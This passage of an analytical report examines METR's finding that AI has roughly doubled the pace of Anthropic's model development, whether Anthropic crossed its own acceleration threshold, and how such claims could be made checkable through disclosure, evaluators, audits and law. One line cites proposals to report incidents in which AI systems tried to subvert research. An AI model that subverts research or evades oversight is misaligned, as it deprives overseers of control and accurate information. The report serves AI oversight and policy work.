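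Anthropic's argument for the redactions is reasonable, because the best evidence that AI speeds up research is probably a detailed account of which uses of AI work, and that account would help rivals. But the same argument can justify removing almost anything interesting, and the redactions also protect the company's trade secrets two weeks before its stock-market listing. Outsiders can't judge whether Anthropic redacted sparingly without seeing the redacted passages.

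Thezvi would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them if there would otherwise have been no report. He supports a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Legislators could then read the full version without competitors seeing it.

Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, complains that the public got the conclusion without the evidence. METR largely agrees, conceding that people have to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal given the stakes.

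### How far to trust METR's judgement

Anthropic could delete information but could not rewrite METR's main conclusions. The redactions therefore hide how METR reached its view without changing the view itself. If Anthropic influenced the result, it more likely did so earlier, through the data it chose to supply and the explanations its staff gave.

METR's conclusion is more convincing because it went against what METR expected beforehand. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of the report's opening, includes METR's explanation of why a marked acceleration would be surprising. Each further improvement tends to take more effort than the last, and progress relies on growing compute, so a company would normally need a remarkable increase in its other inputs to speed up overall. Most of the staff on the project came to believe in the doubling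 anyway.

Still, METR has an interest of its own. It is a donor-funded group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, and faster progress makes its work look more urgent. Considerable disagreement and uncertainty also remained within the team after everyone had seen the internal evidence.

METR found the unpublished evidence more informative, but it also reports that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's were sure what it showed as a whole. Thezvi is therefore partly right to infer that METR published only the arguments it was allowed to make and that the full case is stronger. The full version would probably give a reader more reason to believe in the acceleration, but also to be unsure of its size.

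The faster rise in benchmark scores is the best-supported finding. It has a defined measure and a stated baseline, outsiders saw the scores, and the multiplier could have come out at 1, which would have meant no acceleration. AI is also quite likely responsible for a substantial part of the acceleration, because METR knew of rival explanations and still considered them insufficient. The 80 percent figure deserves much less confidence, because it is an informed guess by people who call it very uncertain, and outsiders can't reproduce it.

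### The public and private risk reports

METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version had a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

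METR used numbers from the private report to calculate what one of Anthropic's leading indicators meant for the pace of progress, and got 1.97. "Less than two" is accurate, but METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative, which seems hard to dispute.

Anthropic kept revising its public figures over the following months:

| When | Where | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | Public risk report | Less than 2x |
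| August 2026 | Private risk report | Just below 2x, possibly above |
| September 2026 | System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5x |
| Before METR's report | System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | About 1.7x |
| November 2026 | METR's assessment | 1.9x on the index, about 2x overall |

The entries don't all measure quite the same thing. The August statements are about how much AI was speeding up research, while the 1.7 and 1.9 compare slopes on the index, regardless of cause. Even so, the September entry looks odd beside the private one from August. "At least 1.5x" is compatible with a central estimate just under 2, but readers of the Opus 5.5 card would not have guessed that the company had privately considered a figure that high a month earlier.

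All of Anthropic's public statements seem to have been literally defensible, and they erred on the low side. A company that only wanted to excite investors would probably have erred on the high side, so the pattern fits better with the incentive to stay just short of a safety threshold. Honest caution would produce the same pattern, since an unreleased model's scores are provisional and, according to the private report, its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low.

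### Whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold

Anthropic's threshold for research acceleration is roughly two years of progress in one year, "attributable to AI". Rodriguez reports that Anthropic plans to be monitoring its own AI development and guarding its models better against theft by the time it reaches that threshold.

In its stock-market filing of 2 November, Anthropic said that no existing model had crossed the threshold. Three days later, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but called it "plausible" that they had crossed the early warning threshold by that date.

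Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but apparently wasn't on the assessment team, whose members she calls her colleagues, went further. She wrote in a comment that thezvi quotes that, based on her reading of the report and Anthropic's policy, the threshold "has already been crossed."

Much of the disagreement comes down to the words "attributable to AI". On a strict reading, AI alone must double the pace. If AI causes 80 percent of the acceleration, the total would have to reach

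1 + 1 / 0.8 = 2.25

before AI's own part reached 2. METR's central estimate is below that, so Anthropic would be close but not there yet. On a looser reading, it is enough that progress has doubled and that AI is the main reason. By METR's best guess Anthropic is then at the threshold already, and Cotra is right or very nearly so.

The choice of baseline could also change the conclusion. Anthropic's earlier definition compared progress with the average for 2018–2024, but METR's comparison starts in March 2024. If the pace before then was slower, as it was for the industry as a whole in Epoch AI's data, the acceleration relative to the older baseline is larger than 1.9, which would favour Cotra. But the earlier definition used effective training compute and METR used benchmark scores, and nobody has published a way to convert between them.

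The looser reading seems closer to the purpose of an early warning. A threshold is meant to trigger precautions before the danger arrives, and if models improve twice as fast, people have half as much time to test each one, however much of the speed-up came from AI. A company that waits until it can separate AI's contribution from everything else may wait a long time, since METR could still only guess at that contribution after eleven weeks of unusual access.

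In his reply, McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and wrote that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much." He promised that in the coming weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the pace of its progress, including where the company stood against its policy, along with new safety and security measures.

### What the report did to forecasts

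Rodriguez reports that some experts expected recursive self-improvement sooner after reading METR's findings. Thezvi had expected something similar and changed his views only slightly. He was more surprised that METR's own team had been surprised, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing an acceleration for months.

He adds that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Benjamin Todd instead extrapolated Anthropic's automation data and found that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and that nearly full automation was plausible by the end of that year.

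Both forecasts rest on limited evidence. METR measured a faster pace of progress after October 2025 than before it, which shows that progress sped up once but not that it will speed up again. Todd's extrapolation is also weaker because the AL4 share can surge even while Claude improves only steadily. And leading research under supervision is some way short of doing it alone. McCandlish summarizes METR's findings as showing that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself.

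METR thinks there is a significant risk of further acceleration. It saw signs that some growth rates had risen again recently, and it found no sign that algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data would run short within 12 months. If that is right, the usual reason for expecting progress to level off doesn't apply yet. But METR changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the eleven weeks as it got more detailed information, and it isn't confident in its final view, which might well have changed again with more time.

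The next year should help show which explanation is right. If AI is the main cause and takes on more of the work, the line on Anthropic's index should get steeper again in 2027. If an ordinary research breakthrough caused most of the recent steepening, the line will probably return gradually towards its old slope as the easy gains run out. Anyone with scores for Anthropic's unreleased models will see which is happening well before the public can.

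## What a checkable claim would disclose, and what secrecy prevents

Because of Anthropic's redactions, readers must take much of METR's assessment on trust. Some of that secrecy is hard to avoid, because how a company divides its chips between projects is excellent evidence but also valuable to rivals. But much of what readers need, such as what a company counted and who counted it, would not help competitors.

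In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan and colleagues propose fourteen metrics: five from experiments, two from staff surveys, three from records of daily work and four from figures about the organisation, such as headcount. Toner and colleagues suggest watching general abilities, benchmarks of research skill and signs inside companies. They rank research skills from engineering through experiments and ideas to strategy, and they knew of no benchmarks for the top two. Benchmarks can give early warning because a model usually gains an ability before a company relies on it. Spending and hiring change later, but they reflect what companies actually do.

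Turning such measurements into a checkable claim takes eight disclosures.

### What the company counted, and since when

The definition and unit are the easiest things to disclose, because a rival learns almost nothing from them. Publishing them in advance stops a company from deciding what its claim meant after the result is in, which was the problem with "90 percent of the code". Chan and colleagues' metric for compute efficiency is a good model. It is the yearly percentage cut in the compute needed to reach a fixed test score. If a score that took 100 units of compute last year takes 50 this year, the cut is 50 percent and efficiency has doubled. In a survey, the definition includes the exact question. METR (2026) asked technical workers separately about speed and value, and could have reported a much bigger gain by asking only about speed.

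A checkable claim would state its baseline period, because a company could otherwise choose a flattering starting point. If output per engineer was 10, 10, 6 and 20 in four successive quarters, the company could report that it had doubled or that it had more than tripled. Publishing the full monthly series would let readers check the choice, but it would also show competitors when output changed, and they could then look at whom the company had just hired or what it had just bought. An auditor could instead inspect the series privately and publish only the lowest and highest multipliers that any reasonable starting date would give.

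### Whose work, and who judged it

Details of the sample show whether the people and tasks were typical. Without them, a company can survey its most enthusiastic users and present their answers as representative of everyone. Chan and colleagues recommend regular surveys that separate different kinds of research task and compare teams, such as safety researchers and the people who train the base model. Rivals would also want that breakdown, because it shows where AI helps most.

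Another of their metrics uses software to track how researchers divide their time, which would show whether AI has saved them time or whether they now spend that time checking its output. Staff may not want their employer to have such records, so an outside organisation could hold the individual data and release only averages.

A reader also needs to know who or what judged the work, in case a company's model is grading its own work too generously. A company can name the judge without revealing its research, but publishing the transcripts of research sessions would reveal it. Outside graders could instead regrade a random sample in the company's offices. If they regraded 200 sessions and disagreed with the original verdict on 10 percent of them, the margin of error would be about 4 points either way, which is precise enough to tell a decent judge from a bad one. Chan and colleagues also propose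 a slower check, which is to measure the share of AI-written code and analysis that has defects, broken down by how closely people had checked it.

### Chips, staff and unreleased models

Readers need compute and headcount figures for the same period to judge AI's contribution, because otherwise they would credit AI with progress that came from extra chips and people. Chan and colleagues want companies to track the number and seniority of their researchers, how they divide compute between activities, and their capital share, meaning compute spending as a percentage of all research spending. A company that spends $3 billion on compute and $1 billion on the rest of its research has a capital share of 75 percent. If those amounts rose to $8 billion and $1.5 billion, the share would be 84 percent.

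That rise might mean that agents were doing work people used to do, or only that the company was training bigger models. How the company divides its compute is more informative, since automation should shift chips towards running agents inside the company. Toner and colleagues suggest comparing how much compute goes to experiments designed mostly by people and how much to those designed mostly by AI. This would show how far managers trust AI's research judgement.

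Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists compute and training information among the commercially sensitive facts the company can't share publicly. The concern is reasonable because a detailed budget shows competitors which ideas a company believes in. An outside reviewer could check the figures, or a government could collect them from several companies and publish only totals.

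Scores for unreleased models show how far the public record lags behind companies' internal models. Toner and colleagues expect that a company may keep its best model to itself for longer if automated research becomes an important advantage, so public models could become a worse guide to internal ones. Companies hide these scores because they reveal information about future products. METR's codenames were a decent compromise. The Indian Express reports that they differ from the ones Anthropic uses internally, so readers could learn that newer models were behind the acceleration without learning much about them.

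### Failures, and a result that would refute the claim

Twelve successful agent projects are much more impressive if the company started 15 than if it started 400. Chan and colleagues expect companies to publish strong benchmark results voluntarily, for marketing and recruitment, but point out that weak results could go unpublished. Describing every dead end would save a competitor months of work, but disclosing only the number of them would not. A reviewer could therefore confirm, without describing any projects, that a company had started 400 and abandoned 310.

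A company should also say in advance what result would count against its claim, because this makes it harder for people to interpret the evidence to fit what they already expect. In an example from Toner and colleagues, some people could take a model's trouble using a mouse and keyboard as proof of limited intelligence, while others could blame a minor fault in the software around it.

Companies avoid doing so because missing a public target is embarrassing and the target may reveal their plans. They could still commit to a forecast without revealing it by publishing its cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document. Changing one comma changes the code, but nobody can practically reconstruct a long document from it. A company could publish the hash of a forecast in January and the forecast itself in December, and anyone could confirm that they matched. Since a dishonest company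 could publish hashes of ten forecasts and reveal only the forecast that came true, an outside body would have to keep a register of all of them.

### "Eight times the code", rewritten

Anthropic's eightfold figure covers a period that has already ended, so the company can't fix a test for it in advance, but it could make a checkable version of the claim about 2027:

> In the second quarter of 2027, the median member of our model-development teams will merge at least four times as many lines of code per working day as the median member did in 2024. We will count only lines still in use 90 days later. We will publish both medians, the size of the teams in both periods and how much their compute for experiments grew. An outside reviewer will recount the lines and grade 300 randomly chosen changes for padding and usefulness. If the ratio is below four, we will stop citing code as evidence that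 AI has doubled our researchers' output.

Using the median keeps a few heavy users of agents from driving the result, and counting only model-development teams leaves out code that has little to do with research. Counting only lines that last 90 days leaves out code that staff soon discarded. If staff discarded a quarter of the old lines within 90 days and discard half of the new ones, an eightfold rise shrinks to about 5.3-fold (8 × 0.5 / 0.75).

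The threshold is four because, in Kwa's simplest model, useful code has to grow fourfold for research output to double. A different model would justify a different threshold, so critics could, and should, argue about the number before the results came in.

Anthropic could pass this test and still be wrong about how much AI speeds up its research, because code can survive for 90 days without being concise or important. The 300 graded changes are meant to catch such code. Only the compute figure is sensitive, and the reviewer could replace it with a statement about whether compute had grown faster than in earlier years, much as METR did for training compute. A company that wanted to claim faster progress, rather than just more code, would do better to report compute efficiency, although extra chips for experiments can also improve compute efficiency.

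### Why a model's abilities are easier to check

Nobody can directly test how much Claude sped up Anthropic's research in 2026, because that would mean running the year again without Claude. A claim that a released model can solve a set of problems is easier to check, since anyone who doubts it can give the model the problems.

Experiments can supply part of the missing comparison. Chan and colleagues propose giving the same research tasks to people alone, AI alone and people working with AI. This would measure a labour multiplier for those tasks, but the result would depend on the tasks chosen and how skilled the people are. Long, vague problems favour people working with AI, while well-defined ones favour AI alone. Trials from different years are also hard to compare, because each new group of people will have different skills.

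If a company ran its own trial in which some researchers gave up AI for a month, they would still use data, tools and code that agents had built, so the trial would miss some of AI's contribution. It would also provide little evidence about the progress multiplier. A developer trains only a few frontier models a year, and each depends on the work of many teams, so the developer can't train half of a model with AI's help and half without it.

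The other difficulty, and the reason for Anthropic's redactions, is that good evidence of what speeds up research also shows rivals how to do it. If agents found a better way to filter training data, the most convincing proof would include the filter, and a rival could copy it within days. A drug company can publish its trial results because a patent protects the drug, but AI developers mostly protect training methods by keeping them secret. A benchmark score doesn't have this problem because it shows that a model is good without showing how the company made it good.

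### Review under a nondisclosure agreement

Developers can get round secrecy by showing the evidence to a few outsiders who promise not to repeat it. METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report this way, under a mutual nondisclosure agreement, and published its review in May. METR says in an appendix that the official review began on 6 March, when Anthropic gave a small METR team an unpublished supplement and let them discuss it with Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel. METR sent its list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April.

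Anthropic could redact sensitive information, and METR could say whether it had, but Anthropic made no redactions. Because the process was still a pilot, Anthropic also had a general right to veto publication. It allowed METR to say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so people would at least have had reason to suspect a veto if nothing was published. METR said it wanted future agreements to allow redactions but not a general veto.

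A company's power to block reviews is a problem even when it lets a particular review through, because it can skew which reviews the public sees. Suppose half of 100 reviews are critical and companies block half of those. The public sees 50 favourable reviews and 25 critical ones, so two-thirds of the published reviews are favourable instead of half. Readers can't correct for this without knowing how many reviews the companies blocked.

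Showing drafts to Anthropic gave the company a chance to fix the miscounted survey answer, but it also left two versions of the review in circulation. METR recommends the original, which still includes the complaint. METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave so much evidence out of the public version, which is one of the things an outsider would most like to know.

### Embedded evaluators

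An embedded evaluator sees more than a reviewer who receives selected documents. Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that it had begun to embed a team from METR. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters story, reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings about risks, incidents and its practices, but it can demand narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly dispute these without revealing the redacted material.

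These terms are much better than those of the May review. According to CNA, both Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, and Anthropic became more open as negotiations went on. The day before the announcement, METR had proposed that developers also allow private interviews with staff and timely publication.

Few evaluators have this much freedom. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access:

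| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, on chemical and biological weapons |
| 2 | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact | None named |
| 3 | Close to an employee's | Similar to tier 2 | METR |

Anthropic is also working with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, and has held early talks with Hugging Face. UA.News' *Anthropic відкрила шістьом дослідникам METR доступ рівня співробітників* reports that OpenAI has promised a similar approach, but as of December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have announced a team with comparable access.

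The obvious limitation is that there are only six evaluators, and Anthropic has nearly 900 employees for each of them. Anthropic compared its plan to the resident examiners that regulators place in large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs replies that banks get teams of examiners who follow procedures established over decades. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he says, and he expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. Six people could still check a few figures thoroughly, provided they chose the figures themselves.

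A less obvious limitation, but a more important one for claims about research speed, is that METR's team can't see model architecture, the basic design of the network. A better architecture is one of the main rival explanations for faster progress, so evaluators who can't see it will struggle to say how much of a speed-up came from the design and how much from the agents.

Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. But it still chooses them, and METR needs access to do its work. An assessor the company can replace offers weaker protection than one a regulator appoints. Transformer's *California’s surprisingly good AI policy report* quotes a 2025 expert report to the state, which argued that tobacco and energy companies undermined evidence of risk while they controlled the data, and that third-party assessment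 could have helped officials respond.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, has a more basic objection. Speaking for herself and not for METR, she argues that talk of auditing is premature because companies don't make structured, standardised claims that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. She also argues that the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on "opaque judgment". When an evaluator reports that research seems to be about twice as fast, the judgement comes from someone with less at stake than the company. That is an improvement, but other researchers still can't check the judgement for mistakes. Publishing definitions, baselines and counts of failures would answer part of her objection without revealing any training methods.

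### Accountants and delayed publication

Accountants already vouch for facts that a company won't publish in full. In an attestation, management makes a statement and an accountant tests it against agreed criteria. An accountant could recount the merged lines of code in the repository, confirm that a survey went to a random sample, or check that a company hadn't dropped unsuccessful projects. The public would see the statement and the accountant's opinion, and the records would stay private.

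Cotra's objection is especially strong here because an accountant needs criteria to test against. Accountants have rules for when a company may count a sale as revenue, but they have no settled rules for when Claude "leads" a project. An accountant could certify that a company followed its own definition, however generous, and readers might mistake that for an endorsement of the conclusion. The company would also be paying the accountant. Attestation therefore suits headcounts, spending and output figures much better than attribution.

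A simpler option is for a company to publish its monthly series, or the redacted parts of an outside assessment, after 18 months, when rivals would have found many of the methods themselves. Researchers could then check whether the company's earlier claims were accurate, and a company that expected this would have some reason to be careful from the start. But if AI is doubling the pace of research, 18 months of work now brings three years of progress at the old rate, so the evidence would arrive too late for the decisions it was meant to inform. A company could also keep extending the delay unless it had set the date in advance and left a copy of the material with someone else.

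### Governments and whistleblowers

Chan and colleagues recommend that governments build systems for confidential reporting. They suggest starting with AI's role in major decisions, incidents in which AI systems tried to subvert research, how compute is divided, and the capital share. Unlike an evaluator, a government can require the same measure from every developer and doesn't need to be invited.

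The government could then publish totals for the industry, but with so few companies, totals don't hide much. Suppose three developers use 10, 20 and 30 units of compute to run research agents. If the government publishes a total of 60, the largest developer knows that its two rivals use 30 between them. With only two companies reporting, each could work out the other's figure. Officials may also lack the expertise to interpret what they receive, and some governments would want the recipe for themselves. Kelsey Piper's proposed subpoena would create another place the full METR report could leak from.

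Employees can reveal things that no official thought to ask about. But SB 53 mainly protects whistleblowers who work on safety risks, so an engineer who knows that a survey left out sceptical colleagues probably isn't covered.

Federal securities law may help that engineer more, if the false figure misled investors. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects in cases with sanctions above $1 million, and it bars companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop people from reporting possible violations. But a misleading figure may be accurate, which leaves a whistleblower with nothing wrong to report. Employees who own shares also have a financial reason to stay quiet.

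### What outsiders can measure without permission

Outside indicators avoid the problem of access. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked at four measures of capability. For each, it fitted several curves to past data, including a straight line and one that bends sharply upwards, and tested which best predicted results it had held back. This guards against choosing a sharply bending curve just because it fits past data. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration.

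Epoch AI attributed this to reasoning models, which people could have developed with little help from AI agents, so the result is weak evidence on whether AI caused the acceleration. Public benchmarks also don't cover unreleased models.

Discoveries might be more direct evidence. In August, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had raised the rate of discovery. If AI speeds up research in general, better algorithms should appear in public more often. But AI companies keep many of their best algorithms private, and a higher count may mean only that more people are looking for them.

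Revenue is even easier to misread. Todd calculated that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. He explains that Anthropic was growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold, so combined growth speeds up as Anthropic's share rises. For example, if one company starts with revenue of 90 and triples it every year, while another starts with 10 and grows tenfold every year, their combined revenue grows 3.7-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.9-fold in the third, even though each company's growth rate stays the same.

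Company accounts may eventually be more useful. Chan and colleagues think outsiders could already estimate headcount and the division of compute from public sources. Starting with annual reports for 2027, a US accounting rule will require listed companies to show how much of each main expense is pay. If Anthropic reports its research spending as one of those expenses, readers could use audited figures to calculate the labour share and roughly estimate the capital share. They still won't know which chips ran agents and which trained models.

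Each method leaves a different gap:

| Method | What it can check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Review under a nondisclosure agreement | The reasoning in a particular report | The company picks the documents and may control publication |
| Embedded evaluators | Unreleased models, internal data, staff accounts | Few people, whom the company chose, and readers can't repeat their work |
| Attestation | Counts, spending, samples | No agreed criteria for progress or attribution |
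| Delayed release | Almost anything, eventually | Too late for urgent decisions |
| Reports to government | The same measures at every company | Leaks, limited expertise, totals that are easy to unpick |
| Whistleblowers | False or suppressed figures | Depends on someone taking a personal risk |
| Outside indicators | The pace of public progress | Late, and weak on the cause |

Evaluators embedded in a company come closest to providing what is needed to judge how much of a speedup is due to AI, and attestation could free them from routine counting. Neither would help much if the company could still choose how to define the measure after seeing the result.

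### What the law requires

No California, US federal or EU law in force requires developers to report how much of their research is done by AI or how much faster their models are improving. Toner and colleagues observed in January 2026 that the early transparency laws did not focus on indicators of research automation.

California's SB 53 comes closest to requiring developers to disclose how much AI speeds up their research. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. Internal use includes agents that do research. But a company whose research had doubled in speed could comply without mentioning it if it judged that the speed-up created no catastrophic risk. The summaries are also exempt from the state's public records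 law.

A company's own policy can create a further duty, because SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If that framework includes a research-acceleration threshold, ignoring the threshold could break the law. The company can change the framework, though, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as it can and keep the unredacted text for five years. The five-year rule is a useful model for claims about research speed, because it preserves the evidence for a later investigation.

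The expert report that preceded SB 53 recommended transparency, whistleblower protection, incident reporting and third-party evaluation. The final law requires developers to say how they use outside evaluators but doesn't make them hire any. In September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord that includes a pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

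The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document the compute they used for training and to give this information to the EU's AI Office on request. This would help an official check whether more compute, rather than AI, explains a speed-up, but the requirement covers individual models and not the research done between them.

OpenAI wants the law to require public tracking, which would remove a good excuse for silence because no company would have to reveal its figures while its rivals kept theirs secret. However, if the law only required companies to "track progress", OpenAI could comply by publishing agent-workdays and Anthropic by publishing merged lines of code, and neither would have to disclose a progress multiplier. A useful law would specify the measure and the baseline, require companies to report the number of failures, and let an outside reviewer see the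 compute figures. It could keep sensitive figures confidential, as Chan and colleagues recommend, and make the rest public.

### The claims compared

The table below scores disclosure, not accuracy. "Yes" means readers have the information, "Reviewer" means METR saw it but readers mostly can't, and a dash means the item matters little for that claim. Under "Judge", "Yes" means only that readers know who or what produced the result. The scores involve some judgement, especially where a company disclosed part of an item.

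Anthropic's automation index and METR's comparison of benchmark scores do best in the table. The estimate that AI caused 80 percent of the acceleration is the most important claim, and it depends most on evidence that readers can't see. No claim gets a "Yes" in the last column, not even Amodei's forecast or OpenAI's target, which were made before the results.

| Claim | Definition | Baseline | Sample | Judge | Compute and staff | Unreleased models | Failures | Refuting result |
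|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind: AlphaEvolve cut training time by 1% | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | – | – | No | Partly |
| Amodei: AI will write 90% of code | No | – | No | No | – | – | – | Partly |
| Anthropic staff: about 4x output | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | – | Yes | No | No |
| Anthropic: 8x the code | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | – | No | No |
| Anthropic: 76% success on open-ended tasks | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | – | No | Partly | No |
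| OpenAI: 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday | Yes | Yes | Partly | – | Partly | No | No | No |
| OpenAI: research intern achieved | Partly | – | No | Partly | – | No | Partly | Partly |
| Anthropic: Claude leads 26% of research | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – | No | No |
| METR: Anthropic's models improving 1.9x as fast | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Reviewer | Yes | No | Partly |
| METR: AI caused about 80% of the acceleration | Partly | Yes | – | Yes | Reviewer | Reviewer | No | No |
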